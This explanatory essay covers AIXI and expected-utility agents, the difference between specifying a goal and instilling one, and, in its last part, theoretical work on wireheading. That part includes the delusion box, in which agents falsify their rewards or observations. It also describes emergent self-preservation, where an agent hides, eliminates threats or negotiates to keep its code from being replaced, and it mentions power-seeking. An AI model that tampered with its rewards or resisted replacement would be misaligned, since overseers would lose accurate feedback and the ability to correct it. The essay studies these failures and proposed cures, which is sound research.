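# AIXI, utility functions as given inputs, and the problem of getting an agent to hold a goal

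## AIXI and expected-utility agents: where the goal enters

AIXI, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal artificial agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them as it acts, and has unlimited computing power. The model combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows how probable each consequence is. When the agent doesn't know, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, supplies the probabilities. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it as a standard of comparison and to prove theorems about intelligent agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but concedes that it is arguably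 not the main driver of modern AI development.

AIXI belongs to a larger family of models, the expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function that assigns a value to each possible outcome, and it takes the action whose outcomes have the highest value on average. Every model in the family receives its objective as an input, which someone either writes down or supplies through a signal. Present-day AI systems are instead produced by training, and people disagree about what can be learned about them from a model with a ready-made objective. Following that dispute requires knowing exactly where the objective enters the model.

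### The agent and its environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and the environment returns a percept, such as a camera image. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action. The environment is also a rule, which maps the history and the latest action to the next percept.

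Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers), each of which reads what the other writes and keeps a private work tape. He remarks that this arrangement does not yet have much intelligence in it. The two machines are symmetric, and nothing in the setup gives either one a goal. He gives the agent a goal by splitting its percept into an ordinary observation and a reward, which is a real number, and stipulating that the agent should maximise the rewards it receives. He has the environment supply the reward because people would eventually be that environment and would want to dictate what is good. Rewards may be rare. In chess, for example, the agent could get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

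The words "reward" and "utility" often stand in for each other in this literature, and Hutter himself defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. It helps to keep them apart. A reward is a number that arrives from outside, as part of what the agent perceives. A utility function is part of the agent's own definition: it takes a possible history or outcome and returns a value, whether or not any reward has arrived. With a utility function $u$, the expected-utility rule scores each action $a$ as

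$$EU(a)=\sum_{x} P(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

that is, it lists the possible outcomes $x$, multiplies the value of each by its probability if the agent takes that action, and adds up the products. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Hutter claims no novelty for this part, which he describes as the essence of sequential decision theory in a new notation.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) points out that the expectation is conditional at every step after the first, because the agent has already perceived part of the sequence. The utility function takes a complete sequence of percepts as its input, so the agent forms these sequences by joining its percepts so far to each continuation that its history allows.

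### The formula

All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. AIXI drops the assumption. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of the model in one line. In cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

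where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. The line is easiest to read from the right.

Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Given the agent's actions, $q$ outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has perceived so far and the particular future under consideration. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that have output a wrong percept. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

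The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of the program $q$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a 12-bit program counts a quarter as much as a 10-bit program. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor because it gives more credence to the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the facts equally well.

Further left, the maxima and sums alternate because choices and percepts alternate. Each "max" stands for a decision the agent will make, and each sum averages over the percepts that may follow it. An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose that only two programs still fit the history. The shorter, of 10 bits, gives a reward of 1 for the action "left" and 0 for "right". The longer, of 12 bits, gives 0 for "left" and 3 for "right". Their weights are in a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. (The formula uses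 the raw weights. Dividing them by a constant turns them into probabilities, and, as Mennen notes in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a positive constant doesn't change which action ranks highest.) With one cycle remaining, "left" has an expected reward of 0.8 and "right" has 0.6.

With two cycles left, the agent can use the first reward to learn which program is true before choosing again. Starting with "left" yields 1 + 1 if the shorter program is true and 0 + 3 if the longer one is, which averages to 2.2. Starting with "right" averages to 2.0. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be "left" twice, which averages to 1.6. The extra 0.6 comes from the alternation of maxima and sums. The same alternation explains why AIXI needs no separate drive to explore, as Genewein and colleagues stress. An informative action scores well exactly to the extent that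 the information is likely to raise later rewards.

The bracket, $[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]$, is the only part of the formula that makes one future better than another. The programs and their weights handle prediction, and the maxima and sums handle the search through possible plans. Replacing the bracket with another function of the history leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

### One replaceable term

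Several people have made that substitution. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Heinisch replaces the reward sum with a utility function over whole histories. Hutter's original then becomes a special case in which the utility of a history equals the sum of its rewards. Heinisch writes that "we can just define" such a function, but admits that defining it involves the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns in the world that people value. She considers this strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the utility function has to be known ahead of time.

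Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rigorously define a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function. The original AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and they suggest that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function". Their version accepts any continuous utility function, which here means roughly that events matter less and less to the value of a history as they occur further in the future. Without some such condition, there can be no best policy. For example, suppose an environment gives a single reward, the first time the agent presses a button, of 1 − 1/t if the press comes at step t. Without discounting, pressing at step 10 yields 0.9 and pressing at step 100 yields 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better,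 but waiting forever yields nothing. The formula therefore accepts a wide range of utility functions but excludes a few objectives that one can state in a sentence.

The cleanest view of the slot comes from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In their general form five items describe an agent completely: a utility function $u$, a horizon function $w$ that weights near and distant steps, a prior $\rho$ over environments, a set of actions and a set of observations. The value of a history $h$ at time $t$ is then

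$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The value of a history is its utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action, averaged over the observations that may follow it. The same equation gives the values of those longer histories. Ring and Orseau define four agents that use this equation and differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Horizon |
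|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in the latest observation | the next m steps, all weighted alike |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first satisfy a set goal, otherwise 0 | each further step counts half as much |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, all weighted alike |
| Knowledge-seeking | minus the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | only the step exactly m ahead |

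AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with Solomonoff's weights as its prior. The knowledge-seeking agent is the odd one out, since its utility falls with the number and simplicity of the hypotheses it has failed to rule out. It gains most from inputs that violate its expectations, while the prediction-seeking agent gains most from inputs that never surprise it. These two would behave in nearly opposite ways, and the difference lies in the utility and horizon functions alone. (Ring and Orseau wanted to know which of the four would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs.)

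Saying that the goal sits in one term is a slight simplification, because the horizon function also shapes what an agent does. It sets how much a reward next year counts relative to a reward today. Genewein and colleagues note that no single weighting is correct for tasks without a fixed end, so someone has to choose the weighting as well as $u$.

Heinisch's utility function puts the content of the objective in the agent's definition, while Hutter's reward channel leaves it to whatever determines the environment's rewards, and the agent is defined only to add them up. The practical advantage of a reward channel is that the same agent can be used for different tasks. Hutter reports that one computable approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without receiving the rules. No one had to rewrite the agent between games, because each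 game supplied its own rewards. The drawback is that the agent has to work out from its history what earns reward. AIXI starts out uncertain about this, and the programs it considers include every computable reward rule. It has no uncertainty about the value of reward itself, because the bracketed term in the formula fixes it.

### Paperclips and stamps

A planner small enough to write on one page shows the same structure. It has two actions. Action A yields 10 paperclips with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Action B yields 4 paperclips and 5 stamps for certain. The program reads:

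```
utility(outcome) = number of paperclips in outcome

for each action:
    score = sum over outcomes of probability × utility(outcome)
take the action with the highest score
```

| Action | Score in paperclips | Score in stamps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 |

When utility is the number of paperclips, the planner chooses A. Changing only the first line of the program, to "number of stamps in outcome", makes it choose B. The probabilities and the procedure that searches for the best action are the same in both runs.

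The line can also value a stamp at some fraction s of a paperclip. B then scores 4 + 5s and A scores 6, so the planner chooses B when s exceeds 0.4. If the planner's owner has no use for more than one paperclip, the right line is "1 if the outcome contains at least one paperclip, otherwise 0". B then scores 1 and A only 0.6, so the planner chooses B even though stamps add nothing to the score. We would ordinarily say that both this owner and the first one "want paperclips", but the program needs a different line for each.

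The example combines three things that need separate names. Goal specification is stating the objective that someone wants pursued, as a function, a reward rule or an instruction. Goal instillation is making a system pursue that objective. The finished system holds the goal if it does pursue the objective and would choose differently if something else served the objective better. In the little planner, the programmer achieves all three by typing one line. The program then ranks actions by that line, and anyone can read it to find out the planner's goal.

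Suppose that instead of writing a planner, the owner has a machine generate thousands of small decision programs at random. He tests each one on a series of choices, counts the paperclips, and keeps the program with the highest total. His specification is the same as before, and we can assume it is exactly what he wants. But the line that counts paperclips is now in the selection procedure, and the surviving program need not contain it. That program might follow the rule "if one of the options is a gamble, take it". The rule picks A over B, as the paperclip counter does, and keeps collecting paperclips as long as the gambles are good. If the chance of getting the 10 paperclips drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the gamble is worth 3 paperclips on average, while the certain option still gives 4. The paperclip counter switches to B, but the surviving program still takes the gamble. Nobody ever stated this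 program's objective, if so simple a rule can be called an objective, and its record on the original choices would not have revealed it.

A specification failure occurs when the written objective differs from what the owner wants. If he wants usable paperclips but writes an objective that counts pieces of bent wire, the planner will produce bent wire as efficiently as possible. The owner has instilled the goal he wrote, but he wrote the wrong one. A model like AIXI can represent this failure, but it cannot represent an agent that pursues something other than the written objective, because the agent is defined as pursuing that objective.

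Unlike the planner, a neural network trained by reward doesn't have to consult the reward rule when it turns observations into actions. The reward goes into a training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters. Developers can learn whether anything inside the finished network plays the part of the planner's first line, and what that line would contain, only by studying the network or testing its behaviour. It is not even settled whether such a network plans at all. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question to what degree models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning (training by reward) come to make decisions implicitly.

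People disagree about what this difference implies for the older theory. Some think that giving the agent its objective from outside was a sound simplification, like those any theory makes to study one problem at a time. Others go further and say the formalism emphasizes the right problem, because the hard part is choosing the function. Wyeth takes roughly this position in the comments under *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, an essay on LessWrong. He equates choosing a utility function that matches human values with the alignment problem, and says AIXI "modularized" that problem without solving it. Critics reply that the owner's trouble with the surviving program can't be described in a model where the written objective and the pursued objective are always the same. They add that people who reasoned from such models were slow to see that instilling a goal is a separate problem.

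## The view that supplying the goal from outside is a sound simplification

Hutter raises the question of where a goal comes from in the introduction to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first account of AIXI. He argues that nearly every known facet of intelligence can be described as pursuing a goal, or maximising some utility function, so it is enough to study goal-driven systems. He says that animals have the biological goal of surviving and spreading, and that AI systems should aim to be useful to people. The problem, he writes, is that except in special cases we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance.

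Hutter offers AIXI as a formal solution to "the problem of unknown goal and environment". By this he means a rigorous definition that picks out one answer, which is much less than a method anyone could run. The unknown goal is whatever the people around the agent want from it. AIXI has to learn what earns reward in any case, so an unknown goal becomes a prediction problem, which Solomonoff induction already covers.

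Hutter thought the field needed such a definition because it had never stated its problem properly. He points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those tasks are hard even to define well. With a reward channel, nobody has to write down what good driving is, as long as someone can score it. The reward channel is also why he could later call AIXI complete, in contrast to the general principle of maximising expected utility, which he considers only a partial specification. Nobody has to add a goal to AIXI's formula, because it already uses the sum of rewards as the goal.

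### From a built-in goal to a reward channel

Shane Legg, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, and Hutter made the fullest argument for this arrangement in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condense many expert definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They grant that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without a goal, but argue that nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. So the agent needs a goal, and they ask how it is to know what the goal is.

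The designer could build the goal in. Legg and Hutter reject this because it limits each agent to a single goal, and they want to be able to tell an agent what to do. People do this for one another with language, but that presupposes an ability to understand language that most agents lack. Even with a dog or a cat, explanation doesn't get you far. (This objection has aged. People now give AI systems many of their tasks in ordinary words, though understanding an instruction and pursuing it are different things.)

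Their own proposal combines the two. They add the reward channel and define the agent's goal as maximizing reward. This goal is fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, because the definition leaves open what causes reward. A dog in training may only want treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick the dog can learn.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player's definition stays the same when the coins or the payout change. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads comes up in 64 per cent of tosses, and a good player switches to that guess after some experience. If the coins are fair but the game pays only for wrong guesses, the same player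 should guess zero or two heads, since each is wrong three times out of four.

This is hard to improve on as an account of how an agent can find out what people want from it, but it leaves the narrow goal to stipulation. A dog's trainer can use treats because evolution gave dogs a liking for food. Hutter comes close to this point when he writes that animals survive thanks to reflexes, innate behaviour, a protected childhood and an internal reward tied to the condition of their organs. He concludes that a robot can't start from scratch either and needs some rudimentary built-in abilities. In AIXI, the designer builds in the pursuit of reward by writing the formula, so no further work is needed.

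### Intelligence as earned reward

Legg and Hutter then turn their sentence into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments $\mu$ in which the rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. As in AIXI, simpler environments get more weight.

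Suppose there are only two environments, with description lengths of 2 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.2. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simpler one and 1 in the other scores 0.15 + 0.0625 = 0.2125, so it counts as slightly more intelligent by this measure.

This formula has no separate symbol for the goal. Each environment has its own rule for giving rewards, so a sum over environments is also a sum over goals. The formula also does not restrict how the agent works internally, and $\pi$ could even be a person pressing keys on a keyboard. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one thing. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time and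 otherwise acts at random. AIXI has the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

Their measure counts a difference in goals as a lack of intelligence. They say that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". That exception is important, because an agent that reliably avoids reward in many different environments must be very good at predicting what brings reward, yet it would score below the random agent. A brilliant collector of paperclips would likewise score poorly in environments that reward collecting stamps.

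Supplying the goal from outside does no harm if we want to know how well an agent performs the tasks we set it. Legg and Hutter warn of a related difficulty in testing animals, where a low score may mean that the animal couldn't solve the task or that it never learned what the task was. It may also mean that the animal wasn't hungry enough to try. AIXI by definition always tries to maximize its reward, so its builders could treat performance and ability as the same thing.

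### Training as schooling

Hutter's papers of 2000 and 2003 each cover training in a single short paragraph. He explains that he says little about it because it is not specific to the model and others have written about it at length. He uses "training" to mean a sequence of tasks from simple to complex, in which the early tasks help the agent learn the later ones. He advises presenting enough knowledge, evaluating the agent's outputs sensibly and giving a positive reward to about half of them. Rewarding half the outputs maximizes the information in each reward, because a yes-or-no reward carries one bit when both answers are equally likely but only about 0.47 bits when nine outputs in ten earn a yes.

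This training teaches an agent that already exists. AIXI pursues reward from its first cycle, and training changes only its estimates of which actions will earn reward. When developers today talk about training a neural network, they mean the process that creates the agent. Hutter remarks that the boundary between implementation and training is blurred in AIXI, but he is talking about knowledge, which a designer can build in or present during the first few cycles.

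AIXI's omission of how a system acquires its goal is easy to defend. A theory of optimal action identifies the best action given an objective and a set of beliefs. That action is best for the objective whether or not any real system pursues it, just as a chess position has a best move whether or not the player cares about winning. How players come to care about winning is a question for psychology.

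Hutter set computing time aside in the same spirit, and he describes separating data efficiency from computation time as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose security rests on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Decrypting it is easy for AIXI because the decryption rule is short, so the agent needs very little information to learn it. On a real computer, the same rule would take far too long to run, so the example doesn't show that RSA is insecure in practice.

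Defenders can ask us to treat AIXI's goal the same way, as something held fixed while we study the rest. The comparison is fair, but Hutter handled the two omissions differently. He names uncomputability as the model's major drawback and devotes a chapter to a version that a computer could in principle run, but he treats the goal as settled once the reward channel is in place.

### Any continuous utility function

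The reward channel itself turned out to be unnecessary. Wyeth and Hutter worry that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They add that Hutter originally made reward the target because reinforcement learning looked promising, whereas developers now train frontier systems mainly to predict the next piece of text. They therefore want a class of agents whose final goals are a parameter of the model.

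Others had already sketched such agents, for example in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Wyeth and Hutter supply the conditions under which such an agent has a best policy. Their main condition is continuity, which requires that the highest and lowest utilities still possible after the first $n$ steps of a history both converge to the utility of the full history as $n$ grows.

A sum of discounted rewards passes this test. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can change the total by at most 1/1024. The button fails the test because its single reward grows the longer the agent waits to press it. However long the agent has waited, it could still end up with nothing or with nearly 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

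The generalisation also raises a choice that is easy to miss in the original model. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses output a few percepts and then nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. In the usual version, the agent counts the rewards received before the output stops and treats every later reward as zero. A general utility function has no such default, so whoever writes it has to decide how to value a history that breaks off.

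Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. With the weights used above, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. They also consider treating the missing part of the history as something the agent doesn't know, and valuing it by its worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 per step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

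Whoever supplies the goal has to settle more than it first appears, and Wyeth and Hutter call their own analysis exploratory and not very deep. They still have the goal supplied from outside the agent. Their wish for a "modular" utility function depends on this arrangement, because you can swap a module without rebuilding the rest.

### A limit on behaviour

No one has built a system whose internal workings resemble AIXI. Defenders of the model reply that it describes what an agent would do if it acted optimally, not how the agent works internally. On this reading, a highly capable system's behaviour will increasingly look as if the system had a utility function, even if it contains nothing like a written one.

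The argument for this view starts from the fact that conflicting desires are wasteful. A trader who pays a small fee every morning to swap his stamps for paperclips, and another every afternoon to swap them back, ends each day with the same goods and less money. Whatever he wants, he would get more of it by valuing stamps and paperclips at a fixed rate of exchange. A system that gets better at achieving what it wants will remove such conflicts, and a system without them is easy to describe as maximising some utility function. Adults fit this description better than small children do, but not well, so the argument mostly concerns systems that are better at long-term planning than people.

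Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as a limit of this sort. They ask what might lie beyond human-level AI, and they note that we can study this from below, by extrapolating from current systems, or from above, by studying the theoretical maximum. Their maximum is the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. It applies to every agent, however it was built, but only as an average over all computable environments. A more specialised learning algorithm may well beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set becomes broader. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a modern combustion engine.

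They also specify that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, should be compared with a network architecture together with the algorithm that trains it. To compare AIXI with a finished language model, we first have to give it the same training data. AIXI uses one formula both to learn and to act, and rewards are always part of that formula, whereas a finished network may go on acting after training has stopped and no rewards arrive. We therefore can't infer what the finished network is trying to do from an upper limit on how well the architecture and training algorithm perform together.

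The argument from waste has a similar gap. It gives us a reason to expect that capable systems will behave as if they maximised *some* utility function, and leaves open which one. A perfectly consistent stamp collector wastes nothing and is as good an expected-utility maximiser as a perfectly consistent paperclip collector. If the owner wanted paperclips, the stamp collector's consistency is no help to him. (Whether trained systems in fact come to seek reward as AIXI does is a separate question, and partly an empirical one.)

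### What holds by construction

The simplification is sound for a program that literally computes the argmax, because such a program pursues whatever utility function it is given. The claim that it was given $u$ but really pursues a different function, $u'$, is meaningful only if, in some situation where $u$ and $u'$ favour different actions, the program takes the one that $u'$ favours. But that action would have a lower expected $u$ than another available action, and we assumed that the program never takes such an action. The program can still fail to achieve its objective if its beliefs are wrong, and the proof assumes that nothing rewrites $u$ while the program is running.

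A program that only approximates the argmax already calls for more care. Legg and Hutter describe an agent at the bottom of a playground slide. In cycle $k$ it can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives $2^{-(k+1)}$. Over the first two cycles, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. A planner that looks only one reward ahead will rest forever. Its designer wanted the highest total reward but got a program that maximises the next reward. The designer can find the cause, though, because the planner's horizon is set in the code.

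Hutter's computable version of the model, AIXI*tl*, shows what it takes to keep a guarantee while choosing among programs of any kind. It considers every program of up to $l$ bits. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* admits only programs for which it can find a proof, within a set length, that they never overestimate this reward. It then runs each admitted program on the history so far, allowing it $t$ steps, and takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

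This resembles the method of the paperclip owner who generated thousands of small programs at random and kept the best, since both procedures ignore how a candidate works inside. The owner, however, judged the candidates by their past record and then let the winner run unsupervised. AIXI*tl* requires a proof that covers every possible history, and it repeats the selection in every cycle, so a program can't stay in control just because it scored well earlier. This takes an enormous amount of computing time, on the order of $2^{l}\cdot t$ per cycle, which doubles with every additional bit of program length, and the search for proofs adds more. Hutter also concedes that a program may act well and still not be selected because it can't justify its actions with a high enough figure.

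Developers who train a large neural network have no such proof. They adjust the network according to how it does on a finite sample of situations, then use it in others. The network may have come to pursue the training objective, and nothing in the theory of AIXI counts against that. But the proof above starts from a program that computes the argmax of a given function, and it is uncertain whether a trained network does this. Anyone who argues from AIXI's behaviour to a trained network's therefore needs a further premise, that training has produced something which maximises the training objective, and must support it with evidence from outside the definition of AIXI.

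## The view that the hard part is choosing the right utility function: wireheading and its proposed cures

Some researchers are worried because they assume that an advanced agent will maximise whatever function its designers give it. If the function counts reward, the agent gains as much by taking control of the reward signal as by earning the reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1.

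Researchers call this wireheading. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats kept pressing the button that activated the wire and neglected to eat.

People who hold this view think the formal models were useful because they exposed the danger early and showed where it comes from. AIXI would wirehead because the term that ranks its futures adds up rewards, so the remedy is to put something better in that term. The agent would pursue the replacement just as single-mindedly, so choosing it is the hard part. Everitt and Hutter ask how to design good goals for *arbitrarily* intelligent agents, which rules out any goal that is safe only until the agent is clever enough to find the loophole.

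### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the worry, beginning with an ordinary mistake in reward design. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon discover that driving in circles satisfies both conditions. This robot still has to drive to earn its reward, whereas the delusion box lets an agent bypass the world by changing its percepts on their way from the environment.

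With the box in place, each action has two parts. One part goes to the environment as usual. The other is a small program, which the box runs on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent perceives only the program's output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know about the box from the start, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign some probability $P$ to the box's existence.

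For a reward-maximising agent, the best program leaves the rest of the percept alone and replaces the reward with 1, the maximum. To see when the agent will choose it, let $\bar r$ be the average reward that it expects without the box. Using the box yields 1 if the box exists. If it doesn't, suppose the agent gets nothing, so that its expected reward is $P$. Without the box, the agent gets $\bar r$ if the box exists. If it doesn't, suppose, generously, that the agent gets the maximum anyway, so that its expected reward is $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent will then use the box no later than when

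$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 0.67 if the agent averages 0.5 without the box, and 0.91 if it averages 0.9. An agent that does better without the box has less to gain from it, so it has to be more certain. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as the agent's average without the box is below the maximum, so enough evidence for the box will always push the agent past it.

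The true threshold may be far lower, because both assumptions counted against choosing the box. The agent loses nothing by trying it in this set-up, since it can send a sensible action to the environment in the same step. If the two choices earned the same when there was no box, any probability above zero would be enough.

Removing the reward doesn't prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but it can fake the observations that count as success. The value of success halves with each step of delay. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes 3 steps, while actually achieving the goal takes 10. If the agent assigns probability $P$ to being able to fake the observations, faking them is worth at least $P/8$, while actually achieving the goal is worth at most 1/1024. The agent will therefore fake them if $P$ exceeds 1/128.

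The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box. It programs the box to output a sequence that it can predict perfectly, which blots out the complicated world behind it. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a sequence that it wrote itself. It can learn from the box that there is a box, but to learn anything about the environment behind it, the agent has to look. Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent won't use the box *consistently*. They argue the point for a version that already knows the true environment, and say they expect the learning version to behave similarly. (They call all of their results "statements" with "arguments", and add proofs only where they can.)

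They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This is little help to someone who wants an agent to play chess or drive a car. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and that people need a cure that works for agents with all sorts of goals.

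### From collecting reward to staying intact

So far the agent has had nothing to lose by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, though a device outside the environment still runs the program. The agent can now die, in the sense that the environment may replace its program with another.

In a simple case, the program can be only the original reward maximiser or a "simpleton", which takes the same action forever and sets the box to output zeros. The original, with the box set to 1, receives the maximum reward at every step, and the simpleton never receives any, so a reward of 1 arrives exactly when the original program is still in place.

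A survival agent has a utility of 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In this case, it assigns the same utility to each step as the reward maximiser does. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same behaviour is best for both. Ring and Orseau prove this only for agents that already know their environment, but they think it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the limit. The chess player's self-preservation follows from the reward, the box and the risk of losing the box, even though nobody wrote it into the objective.

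The reward maximiser is also well equipped to survive, because it has to falsify only one number and can keep watching the world for threats. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace its whole view of the world to benefit from the box, so it can't watch for threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a cruel dilemma, because the information it needs to survive brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent, because staying alive isn't enough to surprise it.

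*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates wireheading in a web browser. The agent is a scaled-down version of AIXI that considers a limited set of environments instead of every computable one. It searches a maze of square tiles for a reward dispenser. One tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser normally until this tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. Afterwards, every action is equally rewarding, and the agent no longer tries to do anything useful.

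Aslanides says wireheading is almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do, and designed the maze to illustrate this, so the result isn't independent evidence for the claim. The agent turned towards the tile before ever standing on it, so its planner must already have predicted what the tile would do. Given that prediction, a six-step search was enough to produce the behaviour. The demonstration doesn't show how a system would come to make such a prediction about its own sensors.

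### Scoring the history

Daniel Dewey proposed two alternatives to reward in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to *Model-based Utility Functions*, he argued that reinforcement-learning agents would alter their environments to get reward whether or not they did what their designers intended. The simpler alternative keeps AIXI's way of planning, but the agent maximises the expected value of a designer-written utility function $U$ over histories instead of reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit Dewey with naming this rule "observation-utility maximization".

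Defining utility over observations instead of reward removes the agent's motive for seizing a reward button. If $U$ counts the chess games that the agent's camera shows it winning, a reward of 1 from a hijacked sensor adds nothing to $U$. But the agent could still raise $U$ by pointing the camera at a film of a won game. The goal-seeking agent with the delusion box also has a utility function over its observations, and it still uses the box.

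A history contains the agent's actions as well as its percepts, though, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a function can therefore reward only those histories in which the agent has followed one particular policy. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function that rewards exactly that policy will never reward tampering. In one of their examples, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area, and the function gives reward only if the agent steps up, then steps right, then stops. They admit that this is probably impractical, because it would be easier to program the policy directly. A suitable function therefore exists for any task that a fixed policy can do, but the one they give already specifies how to do the task.

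Dewey's other proposal is the value learner, which starts out uncertain about its own utility function. It has a pool of candidate functions $u$ and a probability for each, which depends on the history $h$. It scores an action $a$ by

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

For example, an agent might think there is a 0.7 probability that its owner wants paperclips and a 0.3 probability that he wants stamps, with each wanted item worth 1. It can make 10 paperclips or 12 stamps. Without asking, making paperclips has an expected utility of 7, and making stamps has an expected utility of 3.6. If it can ask him first, it will make whichever he names, which raises the expected utility to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6. The agent therefore asks, though nobody told it that asking was worthwhile, and the designer didn't need to know which item the owner wanted.

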